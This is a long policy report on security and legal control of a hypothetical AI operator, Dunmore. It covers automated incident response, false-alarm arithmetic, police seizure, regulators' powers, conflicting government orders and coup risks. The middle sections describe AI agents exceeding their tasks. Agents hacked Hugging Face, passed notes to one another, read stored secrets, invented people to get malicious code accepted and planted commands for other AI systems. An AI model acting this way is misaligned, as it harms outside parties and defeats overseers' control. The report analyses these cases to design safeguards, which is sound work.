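Isolating a machine means cutting its network connections while leaving it switched on. It should stay on because a shutdown would erase its memory, which may hold the intruder's tools and stolen passwords. Dunmore should also limit how many machines the software can isolate in an hour, perhaps to 5% of the total. Without a limit, a faulty detector could take the whole system offline one machine at a time.

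Rebuilding an isolated machine too soon can destroy evidence. OpenAI's agents had used one of the company's internal software stores to leave notes for one another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that staff rebuilt the store in early July after it crashed, which cleared the notes. The company's technical report says that OpenAI had preserved the storage. Dunmore should likewise copy an isolated machine's storage before repairing anything.

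Revoking a key means telling every machine to stop accepting it. This is usually safe to automate, and it can be done quickly. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel its agents' stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already done so. But revocation doesn't fix the flaw that leaked the key. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials when it rebuilt the store, and the agents were back on the internet the same day.

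If Dunmore destroys the only key that decrypts a backup, it in effect erases the backup, so software should not be able to destroy such a key alone. Software should not be able to revoke the stop keys alone either, because an intruder could then disable the lawful stop by making those keys look stolen.

An automatic halt of the whole system has a similar weakness. If the system shuts down whenever it detects a serious attack, anyone who can imitate one can shut it down without forging an order. Halting a single suspicious instance is much less risky because the others keep working. The decision is harder when a hijacked system is already hurting people, since waiting ten minutes for a person could be worse than a false alarm. Dunmore could reduce the need for an automatic halt by letting the software cut off the instances' access to outside systems while leaving them running.

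Erasure is rarely urgent if Dunmore limits its outgoing data to 1 megabit per second. In an hour a thief could take 450 megabytes, which is about 0.3% of the model even after the 14-fold compression described earlier, so the operator can use that hour to find someone to look at the evidence. A thief with physical access to the machine leaves less time, but the disks are encrypted, so the machine only needs to delete its own copy of the key. If the key holders keep another copy elsewhere, Dunmore can restore the machine after a false alarm.

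### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose Dunmore handles a million sessions a day, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones, which would be very good for a real product. On an average day it raises

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 correct alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

That makes about 1,010 alarms, of which 1% are real. Innocent sessions outnumber hostile ones by 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among innocent sessions produces far more false alarms than real ones.

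Whether software should act on such an alarm depends on the stakes. Let *P* be the chance that an alarm is real, *B* the harm prevented by acting at once instead of waiting for a person, and *H* the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is worthwhile if

*P* × *B* > (1 − *P*) × *H*

With *P* at about 1%, *B* has to be more than 101 times *H*. Isolating a machine probably passes this test, since a mistake delays a few customers by ten minutes and a correct response may stop an intruder from reaching the weights. Erasing the only copy of the model fails badly, because the operator would certainly lose the model, whereas a theft would have left the operator with the original.

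A better detector doesn't solve this. For half the alarms to be real, it could flag no more than about one innocent session in 100,000. If it flagged only one in 10 million, 99% of alarms would be real, but it would still raise a false alarm every ten days. A system that erased data at each alarm would erase it by mistake about 36 times a year.

Requiring two detectors to agree helps more, if they make different mistakes. Two independent detectors of the original quality would both flag 9.8 of the 10 hostile sessions and raise one joint false alarm a day, so 91% of their joint alarms would be real. But detectors often react to the same oddities, such as a customer who suddenly sends ten times as much traffic. If the second detector also raised 10% of the first one's false alarms, the pair would produce 100 joint false alarms a day, and only 9% of joint alarms would be real.

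Dunmore can't pass every alarm to a person. At ten minutes each, 1,010 alarms a day would take 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its alarms, which is how it noticed the July attack. The intruders had moved through several of its clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

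People also dismiss real alarms. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 22 days after the alert. A person who has to approve a response may well choose to do nothing, particularly if most earlier alarms were false and stopping would delay a colleague's work.

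Dunmore should therefore let the software act first when a response can be undone, and have a person review the action afterwards. In the June case, software could have isolated the affected machines while staff argued about whether to continue. If a response can't be undone, the software should only isolate machines and preserve copies until people have examined evidence from a source other than the detector that raised the alarm. Two people should have to approve an erasure, because an attacker can bribe, deceive or threaten one person. The delay does little harm if the isolation works. If the isolation fails, the software is still allowed to delete a captured machine's copy of a key that Dunmore holds elsewhere.

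### Intruders with a warrant

Some of the people who break into Dunmore's machines may have a right to be there. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that FBI agents had entered hundreds of computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. Hackers had installed back doors on the computers, and a court had allowed the agents to use them to copy the malicious code as evidence and then delete it. Many owners learned of this only afterwards, and an owner watching at the time would have seen a stranger enter through a hacker's back door and delete a file.

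The FBI expects to do more of this kind of work. According to Mondaq's *Declassified*, its September 2026 strategy includes a programme of court-authorised tools for remote collection, surveillance and disruption, to be used when ordinary methods are not enough. The bureau also promises to collect evidence by the least intrusive feasible method.

Police may also search a building secretly under a warrant that lets them tell the owner later, or they may log in with seized passwords. In 2017, after German police arrested the two administrators of Hansa, an online drug market, Dutch police ran the site for nearly a month without its users or moderators noticing anything unusual. At Dunmore, officers using an arrested administrator's password would look the same to the defences as a thief using it.

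Since August 2026, a US presidential memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), has allowed private companies to break into foreign criminals' systems on the government's behalf, in some cases "with the intent to remain undetected". If a company finds that it has unintentionally targeted an American's system, it must stop, limit its use of what it collected and notify the government. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell the owner, who might never learn that the intruder was working for the government.

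Dunmore can't train a detector to recognise lawful intruders. If police entered its systems covertly once in ten years, that entry would be one alarm among about 3.7 million others. Giving the software a list of police addresses to ignore would also help any hacker who obtained the list to avoid detection. The operator therefore has to choose responses that do little damage if the intruder is a police officer. Isolating the machine interrupts a covert search, but the evidence survives and the police can return openly with their warrant.

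An automatic response that erases or moves data can do much more damage. Suppose officers with a warrant arrive at Dunmore's first site and open a rack:

1. A tamper switch on the rack erases the keys to its disks.
2. The software that balances work between sites registers the loss of the machines and restarts their instances at the other two sites, one of which may be in another country.
3. The nightly backup copies the new state of the system over the old one.
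4. A week later a routine timer deletes the logs.

Each of these functions has an innocent purpose, and Dunmore's engineers may never have considered them together. But the officers leave with disks they can't read, while the system they came to examine runs abroad. American law makes it a crime to knowingly destroy or move property to prevent a lawful seizure. A court might forgive a rule that an engineer wrote a year earlier to guard against burglars, but it would probably be less forgiving if managers had seen the warrant and left the rule on.

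Dunmore needs a legal hold, a setting that suspends deletion and overwriting throughout the system when the authorities ask for evidence. Within weeks of the July attack, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios.

An inspector who reads only the written policy would probably miss the problem, because it comes from the settings of several programs. It is better to ask for a list of every event that makes the software delete, move or lock something, and then to stage a search. The inspector puts a marked dummy file and a test instance on one rack, has the rack opened as officers would open it, and checks the next day whether the file is still readable and where the instance is running. A rule that erases data whenever a site loses contact with headquarters is especially worrying, since police often cut the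 network before a search.

The inspector also needs to know whether anyone has removed entries from the logs. Dunmore can make deletions detectable by including in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one and sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider every hour. If someone later deletes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. The fingerprints can't reveal events that the software never recorded, so the inspector should also check that the log describes the staged search correctly.

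### When the defence is the fault

Defensive software can cause a disaster even when there is no intruder. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update meant to detect a new kind of attack. The update used 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

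CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to repair them one at a time, often by hand. Some technicians also needed a recovery key for an encrypted disk, but the key was stored on another computer that had crashed. An action that looks easy to undo may be hard to undo if the same fault disables the tools for undoing it.

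Security software needs deep access to a computer to stop an attacker, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to everyone at once, because protection against a new attack is most useful early, and 8.5 million computers crashed. If it had sent the update to 1% of them first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The other 99% would have gone without the new protection for that hour, which is a small risk unless an attack is already under way. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they install such updates.

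Dunmore should update one site, wait a day, and then update the other two. It should also keep the tools for reversing an update, including any recovery keys, on machines that don't run the same security software.

### Agents that exceed their task

The CrowdStrike software followed its instructions and crashed. An AI agent in charge of Dunmore's defences could also fail by doing things nobody had told it to do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes this happening in July 2026, while the institute was testing whether models could solve a hacking exercise. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the permitted scope and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions.

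| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

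Dunmore can't use these rates to estimate how often its own agents would misbehave. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, deliberately allowed internet access, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. The runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Still, some agents exceeded their scope even with correct instructions, and AISI hadn't expected anything so severe.

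Very hard tasks also played a part at OpenAI. The test its agents were taking had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack on Hugging Face. The agents rarely gave up, and some moved on to other companies' computers in search of answers.

The attack gave the agents control of much more than they needed. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring sensors. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their assigned tasks, which may have taught them to do it more often.

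"Keep intruders out" is also a task that nobody can finish. An agent that pursued it too eagerly might lock out an administrator who logged in from an unfamiliar hotel, or break into a supplier's network to find out where an attack came from. Dunmore should give its defensive agents narrower tasks, such as deciding whether a machine needs isolating, and an easy way to report that they are unsure and hand the case to a person. These instructions will probably help, but separate controls have to enforce the limits. The agents shouldn't hold keys that would let them erase data, change their own permissions or connect to outside networks, or be able to alter the software that monitors them.

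Attackers can also try to give a defensive agent new instructions. In the British tests, an agent tried to plant commands where it expected other AI systems to read them. An agent that sorts alarms spends all day reading text written by attackers, so Dunmore should assume that some of this text will fool it.

AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and general security monitoring had caught it only because one agent used an anonymity network. The institute is now adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. There is a strong case for letting it do so without waiting for a person, because a blocked outgoing connection is easy to restore, while a deceptive message can't be undone once a stranger has read it.

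### Whether a company may hit back

A company may generally monitor its own network and block hostile traffic there. Hacking back usually means acting on someone else's network, according to the legal publication Lawfare. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing other people's computers without permission, with no exception for victims. Employees who broke into an attacker's machine could go to federal prison, according to another Lawfare article.

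People have argued since at least 2013 for relaxing this rule. In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill that would let the president issue American hackers letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to attack enemy vessels. *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) says the hackers would raid "cartels, cybercriminals, and foreign adversaries".

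The August memorandum is more cautious. The government vets the companies, signs contracts with them and may require a bond of at least $1 million. Officials from the justice and homeland security departments review every operation and must approve it in writing. They can't approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone. According to KMUW's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026), the memorandum doesn't change the anti-hacking law and relies on the companies working for the government.

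Supporters have a reasonable case that the government needs help. Nikita Shah and Emily Harding write in CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that cybercrime costs the United States over $20 billion a year by some estimates, and that its agencies have as much work as they can handle. Large technology companies run much of the infrastructure that criminals use, and some have intelligence capabilities comparable to a state's. Shah and Harding think these companies could help the government act faster and on a larger scale, particularly against ransomware gangs and online scam centres.

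Opponents worry most about who would get hurt. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* lists harm to innocent people, damage to ongoing investigations and further attacks on the original victims. According to IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026), critics complained of harm to third parties when Microsoft took down the Citadel network of hijacked computers in 2013, even though Microsoft had gone through the courts. Companies also fear that cartels would take revenge on their staff.

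It can also be hard to tell whom a company would be attacking. The memorandum covers criminal groups that are neither an institutional part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction, and officials are to assume that a group qualifies unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Shah and Harding read this as forbidding operations against state-associated groups, but the wording seems to allow them against a gang that a government merely funds or tolerates. Shah and Harding say that establishing such links could take months of intelligence work. A company could unknowingly start a quarrel with a foreign state if officials skip that work, but the chance to act may have passed by the time they do it properly. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* adds that methods of identifying attackers remain underdeveloped.

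The companies have doubts too. The memorandum doesn't protect them from lawsuits over damage to third parties, and a criminal trial could force them to reveal their tools and staff, according to Mondaq's *License To Hack?*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that in mid-October the government was still preparing to staff the programme's leadership and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. Shah and Harding suggest beginning with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency. That seems sensible, because investigators can prepare such an operation carefully and a court can return the money if they make a mistake.

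None of this supports an automatic counter-attack. Even the new programme requires written approval for each operation, which rules out a response within seconds. The Hugging Face attack shows why that is wise. If Hugging Face's software had struck back at the machines it could see, it would probably have hit other victims, because the agents were using real users' leaked credentials and public internet services, and had gained access to an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face still did not know which model was behind the attack when it described it on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July.

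If Dunmore wants someone to pursue an attacker, it can give its evidence to the police or to one of the approved companies, which may propose an operation to the government. It can also get permission in advance to act against some outside machines. Peterson and colleagues imagine an "active shield", a network of defensive systems that watch one another and act immediately against any that malfunctions. They would require the design to be open and all sides to deploy it at the same time, so that each participant knew the rules before joining. Dunmore could do something similar on a small scale if its suppliers' contracts allowed its software to disable their equipment on its network during an attack. The contracts should specify what the software may disable, for how long, and who pays if it makes a mistake.

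## Establishing who may lawfully halt, search or seize the system

Dunmore can settle in a contract what its software may do to a supplier's equipment, but it can't negotiate with a police force this way, so it has to know beforehand which officials can make it do what. An official may want to examine the system, stop customers from using it, take equipment or data, or run or close the whole site. Different laws cover each of these actions, and an official who has one power often lacks the others. The table shows roughly how the law stood in late 2026.

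| Power | Who holds it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the system | The European Commission and Chinese regulators by law, American agencies mostly by agreement | The Commission has sent written questions, but has not announced an evaluation of a model |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | The Commission, Chinese regulators, and the US Commerce Department on disputed authority | The United States restricted two models for 18 days in June 2026 |
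| Seize equipment or data | Police with a warrant, in nearly every country | Often |
| Take over or close a facility | Governments, usually only in a war or emergency | Rarely, and apparently never against an AI data centre in the US, the EU or Britain |

### Inspection

The European Commission has the broadest power to inspect. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has enforced the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

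The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It must make the request in a decision that specifies the technical means, the conditions and a deadline. Dunmore can check a demand against these rules, but proving that it came from the Commission is a separate, technical problem.

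Two of the rules are hard to reconcile with Dunmore's security measures. A developer may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and a 1-megabit limit on outgoing data could well impede evaluators working from Brussels, though they could avoid this by working on site. The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logs of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. Because an intruder would ask for the same thing, Dunmore could offer to keep the log but encrypt it with a key that only the Commission holds, which would preserve the evidence if the evaluators turned out to be impostors.

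So far the Commission has publicly used only its power to ask questions. The first requests went out on 24 August according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set dealt with safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission's AI Office can move on to an evaluation. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so it probably can't examine many laboratories at once.

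It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that Dunmore has trained but not released. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission would have no power over an unreleased model until after it had escaped. Companies may contest the official's reading.

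American federal law has no equivalent of Article 92. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation and disclaims any authority to require licences for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Agencies and prosecutors can still demand documents with a subpoena. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation but can't use the law to halt a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

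China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. In October 2026 the British government proposed adding to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, and to penalise those that refuse. Smith (2026) complains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Parliament would have about one day to scrutinise the proposal. She also fears that developers will keep models out of Britain, where they already delay or withhold 7% of the models they release in America.

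### Withdrawal from the market

*Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement and there is a risk of serious harm.

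Withdrawal is much narrower than a halt. Dunmore could stop offering its model to Europeans and still run a thousand instances for its own research. Neither article lets the Commission remove a server or delete the weights. To stop the machines, an inspector would need another legal basis or Dunmore's agreement.

In the United States, the only clear example of the government halting a system is the order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department sent an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The letter came ten days after the executive order that disclaimed licensing.

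Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the department's authority is doubtful. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department this power, which suggests it may not have had it before. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

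The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. The agreement did not settle whether the order was lawful, so another operator that receives such a letter will be just as unsure of its legal position.

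Congress could replace this improvised power with an explicit one. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown once it had consulted the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the timing of any law uncertain.

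The bill has odd gaps. It covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model could therefore be exempt in its first year, when nobody yet knows what it will do. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began. The penalty for defying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day and might decide to pay rather than comply.

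Chinese regulators can already order a generative AI service to suspend operation if it seriously breaks the rules. They have moved quickly against a popular product before, ordering app stores in July 2021 to remove the ride-hailing app Didi days after its parent company sold shares in New York. The app stayed off the stores for about 18 months, and the company paid a fine of roughly $1.2 billion.

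### Seizure, and a bunker that didn't prevent it

Police can seize equipment under ordinary criminal law, without any statute about AI. An American warrant must describe the place to search and the things to take, so a warrant for one rack at Dunmore's first site doesn't let officers take everything in the building. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a warrant for data can require a company under American jurisdiction to produce data it controls, wherever the company stores it. British police can demand the key to an encrypted disk, and a person who refuses can go to prison for up to two years, or five in national security cases.

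The CyberBunker case shows that police can raid a fortified data centre and seize its machines. In 2013 a Dutchman, Herman-Johan Xennt, bought a former military bunker at Traben-Trarbach in western Germany, with several floors underground, and turned it into a data centre. His business promised to ask no questions of its customers, who included Wall Street Market, a large online drug market. German investigators worked on the case for nearly five years before about 650 officers raided the site in September 2019. They arrested several suspects at a restaurant in the town, away from the machines, and seized some 400 servers and two petabytes of data, a thousand times the size of Dunmore's weights file.

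The prosecution was harder than the raid. In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of forming or belonging to a criminal organisation, and sentenced Xennt to five years and nine months. But it acquitted them of aiding about 249,000 crimes by their customers, because prosecutors had not proved that the defendants knew of the individual crimes. Germany's highest criminal court largely upheld the judgment in 2023. Data seized in the raid also led investigators to DarkMarket, another illegal market, which they shut down in January 2021.

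Dunmore is not a criminal host, but its design has similar aims to the bunker's. The bunker's thick walls and guarded doors did not delay officers with a warrant, and the staff were arrested elsewhere, so they had no chance to erase anything. Automatic erasure would have defeated the raid.

### A data centre that the host country may not search

A treaty can protect a data centre from search by the country that hosts it. In 2007 cyberattacks disrupted Estonian government, bank and news websites, and Estonia began looking for somewhere abroad to keep copies of the records it needs to govern. In 2017 it signed a treaty with Luxembourg to store the copies, which include the land register, the population register and court files, in a government-run data centre there. The treaty makes Estonia's premises inviolable, meaning Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and exempts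 the premises from search and seizure. People call the site a data embassy, but the two countries wrote a new treaty because the ordinary rules on embassies didn't clearly cover it.

If Estonia ran a dangerous AI in its data embassy in Luxembourg, Luxembourg's police could not lawfully seize it. Luxembourg might still be able to cut the power or the cables, but that would probably break the treaty. Estonian courts would keep their authority over the Estonian state, so the legal power to stop the system would move from Luxembourg to Estonia. Dunmore can't get this protection by itself, since only governments can make treaties. An inspector who finds an operator's copy inside a data embassy should ask which government sponsored it and which of that government's courts can order a halt.

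The arrangement also depends on everyone knowing who speaks for Estonia. The Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, and the United States kept recognising the old state's diplomats for the next half-century. If Estonia were occupied again, Luxembourg would have to decide whose instructions to accept.

### Taking over or closing the site

Emergency powers are broad, but nobody wrote them with AI in mind. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the American president, after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, close any "facility or station for wire communication" or put it under government control with compensation to the owner. A data centre moves signals over wires, but a court might not accept that this makes it a communications facility. The Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to fill government orders before other customers' orders, but Congress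 let the Act's original power to requisition property expire in 1953.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations that requisition or destroy property. The regulations lapse within seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. The government didn't use this part of the Act even during the Covid pandemic. In September 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, an opposition peer, proposed a more direct power to shut down AI systems and data centres that threaten national security. He called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government resisted, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", as Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports.

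The government's version of the bill would make the communications regulator, Ofcom, responsible for the security of data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own needs. A modern rack of AI chips draws roughly 125 kilowatts, so eight racks would reach the lower threshold. A separate private member's bill would ban superintelligent systems, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Few private members' bills become law.

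China's 2010 defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it orders a mobilisation. The country's cybersecurity law also lets the state restrict communications across a region in a security emergency. A Chinese operator therefore has weaker legal grounds than an American one to dispute whether an emergency order covers its data centre.

### What an inspector should ask for

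A general promise to "comply with lawful orders" tells an inspector very little. It is more useful to ask Dunmore for:

- a list for each site of the officials who can order an inspection, withdrawal, seizure or takeover there, with the statute and the document that each needs
- the orders it has received, how long it took to comply and which ones it challenged (or only their number, where the law keeps them secret)
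- any contract that gives a government priority, special access or a veto over a shutdown
- the country where each holder of a stop key lives

Where the key holders live matters because a court can usually compel only people within its reach. If stopping the system takes three of Dunmore's five key holders, a country's courts can force a stop on their own only when at least three holders live there.

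### When two governments give opposite orders

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, received conflicting orders in 2025. On 30 September the Dutch government used a law from 1952 to take control of the company's important decisions, fearing that Wingtech would move technology and production to China. Four days later China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The Chinese branch then told its staff that they could ignore instructions from the Dutch headquarters, and carmakers on several continents began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Each government had controlled only the part of the company on its own territory.

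Dunmore would probably see the same pattern. If the country hosting its first site ordered a halt and the country hosting its second ordered it to keep running, staff at each site would obey the local police. Dunmore should therefore make sure that each site can stop separately and that the second doesn't automatically take over work a government has halted at the first. Otherwise its load-balancing software will put it in violation of the first government's order.

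Orders to hand over data are harder to separate by territory. An American court may order Dunmore to produce records from a Chinese site, while China's Data Security Law forbids it to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. American judges can weigh the Chinese law but don't have to defer to it. The best protection is to ensure, well before any investigation, that no one in America can retrieve the Chinese records, because doing this afterwards would look like obstruction.

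If one government says the system is dangerous and the other only wants the service, there is a good case for stopping the system everywhere while they argue. But a hostile government could exploit that rule by declaring the system dangerous whenever it wanted to deprive its rival of it. Dunmore could agree with both governments in advance that a foreign safety order causes a short pause, perhaps 24 hours, and that a named court at home decides whether to extend it.

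### When a court may overturn the order

An operator that thinks an order is illegal can usually obey it and sue. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies obeyed under protest and went to court at once. On 2 June, 55 days after he announced the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority for it, and the companies got their mills back. Anthropic did part of this in June, when it complied with the order while publicly disputing it. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set by statute and based on technical facts.

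Dunmore should obey a disputed halt first and argue afterwards, because a court can restore nearly everything except the lost time. If the disputed order is to hand over weights or keys, Dunmore should ask a court for an emergency stay before complying. A judge who later finds the order illegal can tell the government to delete its copy, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

Defying an order is riskier if it comes from a judge. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the US Supreme Court upheld the punishment of civil rights marchers who had disobeyed a court injunction. The injunction was probably unconstitutional, but the Court held that they should have challenged it in court first. A company can sometimes challenge an order respectfully through a test case. In 2014, Microsoft refused to give American prosecutors emails stored in Ireland, accepted a finding of contempt so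 that it could appeal, and won two years later. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act, which gave prosecutors the power they had lacked.

### When officials act outside the law

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Within minutes soldiers entered the offices of the National Election Commission and photographed its servers. Their commanders wanted to copy the servers or remove them to look for evidence of election fraud. Military lawyers objected that this would be illegal, and the team sent to take the servers did not take them. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the legislature voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later.

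Those soldiers had real uniforms and orders from the real president, so even a perfect system for detecting forged orders would have passed them. The staff's best protection was delay, because the legislature needed only one night to act. Dunmore can lawfully gain some time by asking for a written order, reading it with a lawyer, calling the court that supposedly issued it and requiring two people to approve any transfer. These steps will delay ordinary police with a valid warrant by an hour or two at most, but people attempting a coup may not have that long. Dunmore should not ask its staff to resist armed men, so the delay has to come from a procedure the staff can't shorten.

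Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that powerful AI could remove the check that worked in Seoul, which was people's refusal to cooperate. Coups have always needed many people, and some refuse. A leader with exclusive control of a system that could do the work of soldiers, spies and officials would need far fewer. If they are right, the most dangerous order Dunmore could receive would be to work for a particular official, and a government could present that order as an emergency measure.

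The usual answer is that Dunmore should obey the courts. Judges hear both sides, give reasons and answer to higher courts. Dunmore's managers answer to its owners, and if they decided which governments to obey, they would become the small group everyone fears. A government that expects Dunmore to obey a judge also has less reason to send soldiers.

But courts are a weaker safeguard in the cases that matter most. A ruler who has replaced the judges can get a genuine court order. Secret courts hear mainly from the government. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that approves intelligence surveillance turned down 11 of nearly 34,000 applications, although its defenders point out that officials often amend or withdraw weak ones first. And if the captured system is powerful enough, a correct ruling after 55 days may come too late.

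Dunmore can accept the authority of the courts without treating every order alike. It could demand more evidence of authority as the consequences become harder to reverse:

| Order | What Dunmore should want before obeying |
|---|---|
| Stop the system | A written order from an official with power over that site |
| Let inspectors examine it | A formal decision or warrant that sets the scope |
| Hand over weights or keys | A court order, and a chance to seek a stay |
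| Change the model or let officials direct it | A court order under a published law, with notice to the legislature or another independent body |

Some laws will not allow so much caution, because orders issued under them take effect at once or forbid the recipient to tell anyone. Dunmore can't lawfully refuse those orders, but it can ask lawmakers now to exclude control of the model from their scope. It can also avoid building any tool that would let one person secretly redirect every instance.

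Plotters could still exploit the rule that makes the system easy to stop. If legislators relied on Dunmore's system to organise an emergency vote, a halt order from the president's office would stop it when they most needed it. That would be a serious loss, but the service could return the next morning, whereas a president who had gained control of the system might never give it back. Legislators should be able to meet and vote without Dunmore's permission or software.

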